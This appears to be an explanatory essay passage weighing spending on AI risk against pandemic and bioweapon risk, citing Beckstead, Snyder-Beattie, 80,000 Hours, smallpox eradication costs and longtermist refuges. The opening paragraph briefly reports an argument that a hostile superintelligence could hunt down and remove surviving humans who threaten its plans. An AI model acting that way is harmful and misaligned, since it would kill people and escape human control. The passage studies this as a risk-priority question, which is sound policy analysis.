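Some people who worry about humanity's long-term future would give AI much higher priority than pandemics. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser's argument that a hostile superintelligence, unlike a pandemic, could search for survivors and remove any who might threaten its plans. On this view, a dollar spent on AI safety is more likely to prevent a permanent loss, even if pandemics kill more people in the meantime.

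Snyder-Beattie argues that AI risk is probably no more than ten times as important as biological risk. If AI has a 30% chance of causing extinction and biology has a 1–3% chance, he thinks the next dollar could still be better spent on biology, because fewer people work on the worst biological risks and the solutions are clearer. But his figures make AI 10 to 30 times as important. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for engineered pathogens, AI would be 3,000 times as important, and it is hard to see how clearer solutions could make up for that. The argument for working on pandemics mainly to prevent extinction therefore works only if the risk is much closer to the specialists' estimates.

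80,000 Hours also ranks AI somewhat above biological threats, though it notes that the biological danger is less speculative and that experts agree more about what to do. A charity with a fixed budget has to compare the two dangers, but a government has less need to, because it can raise money for measures against both if they are worth more than they cost.

Ranking the two dangers also becomes harder if AI makes pandemics more likely. Snyder-Beattie expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, at least in detection, since recognising a dangerous pathogen should be easier than designing one. But AI might help attackers before anyone has built those defences. He thinks even a 10% chance that AI speeds up bioweapons development is reason enough to hurry, and he wants the first three parts of his plan in place by the end of 2027.

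If he is right, a stockpile bought now is worth more than one bought in 2040. The randomised trial with novices gives some reason to doubt that the danger is so close, although it tested models from 2025. Respirators that keep for ten years or more would still be useful if the danger came later than he fears, while a warning system bought too early would cost money every year before it was needed.

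Others worry that a focus on extinction distorts public health. The objection in The New York Review of Books, that it crowds out concern for nearer disasters, could also apply to diseases that are killing people today. The eradication of smallpox gives this worry some support. It cost about $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and probably saved millions of lives. If it saved only 5 million people, with 50 years of life each, it cost about $6 per year of life. Preventing extinction costs more than that by two of their three methods, even when all future generations count in full. But few health programmes are as cost-effective as smallpox eradication, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie don't suggest abandoning those that are.

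An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, questions whether governments should still combine preparation for natural pandemics with defence against biological weapons. It accepts that this made sense in the past, but argues that an adversary may now be able to design an attack around defences built for natural disease. Separate programmes might be better at anticipating a deliberate attack, but they would lose the advantage of using the same masks, hospitals and laboratories in every outbreak, which is much of what makes preparedness good value.

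Beckstead recommends working to prevent both survivable catastrophes and extinction, partly because it is easier to win support for preventing disasters that most people consider likely. Many measures help with both. For example, clean air in schools reduces influenza every winter and would also slow an engineered pandemic.

The conflict is greater over refuges, which would help few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods" and doubt that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify building many. They suggest that governments should fund refuges up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations, and that people who care about the distant future should try to persuade others to pay more.
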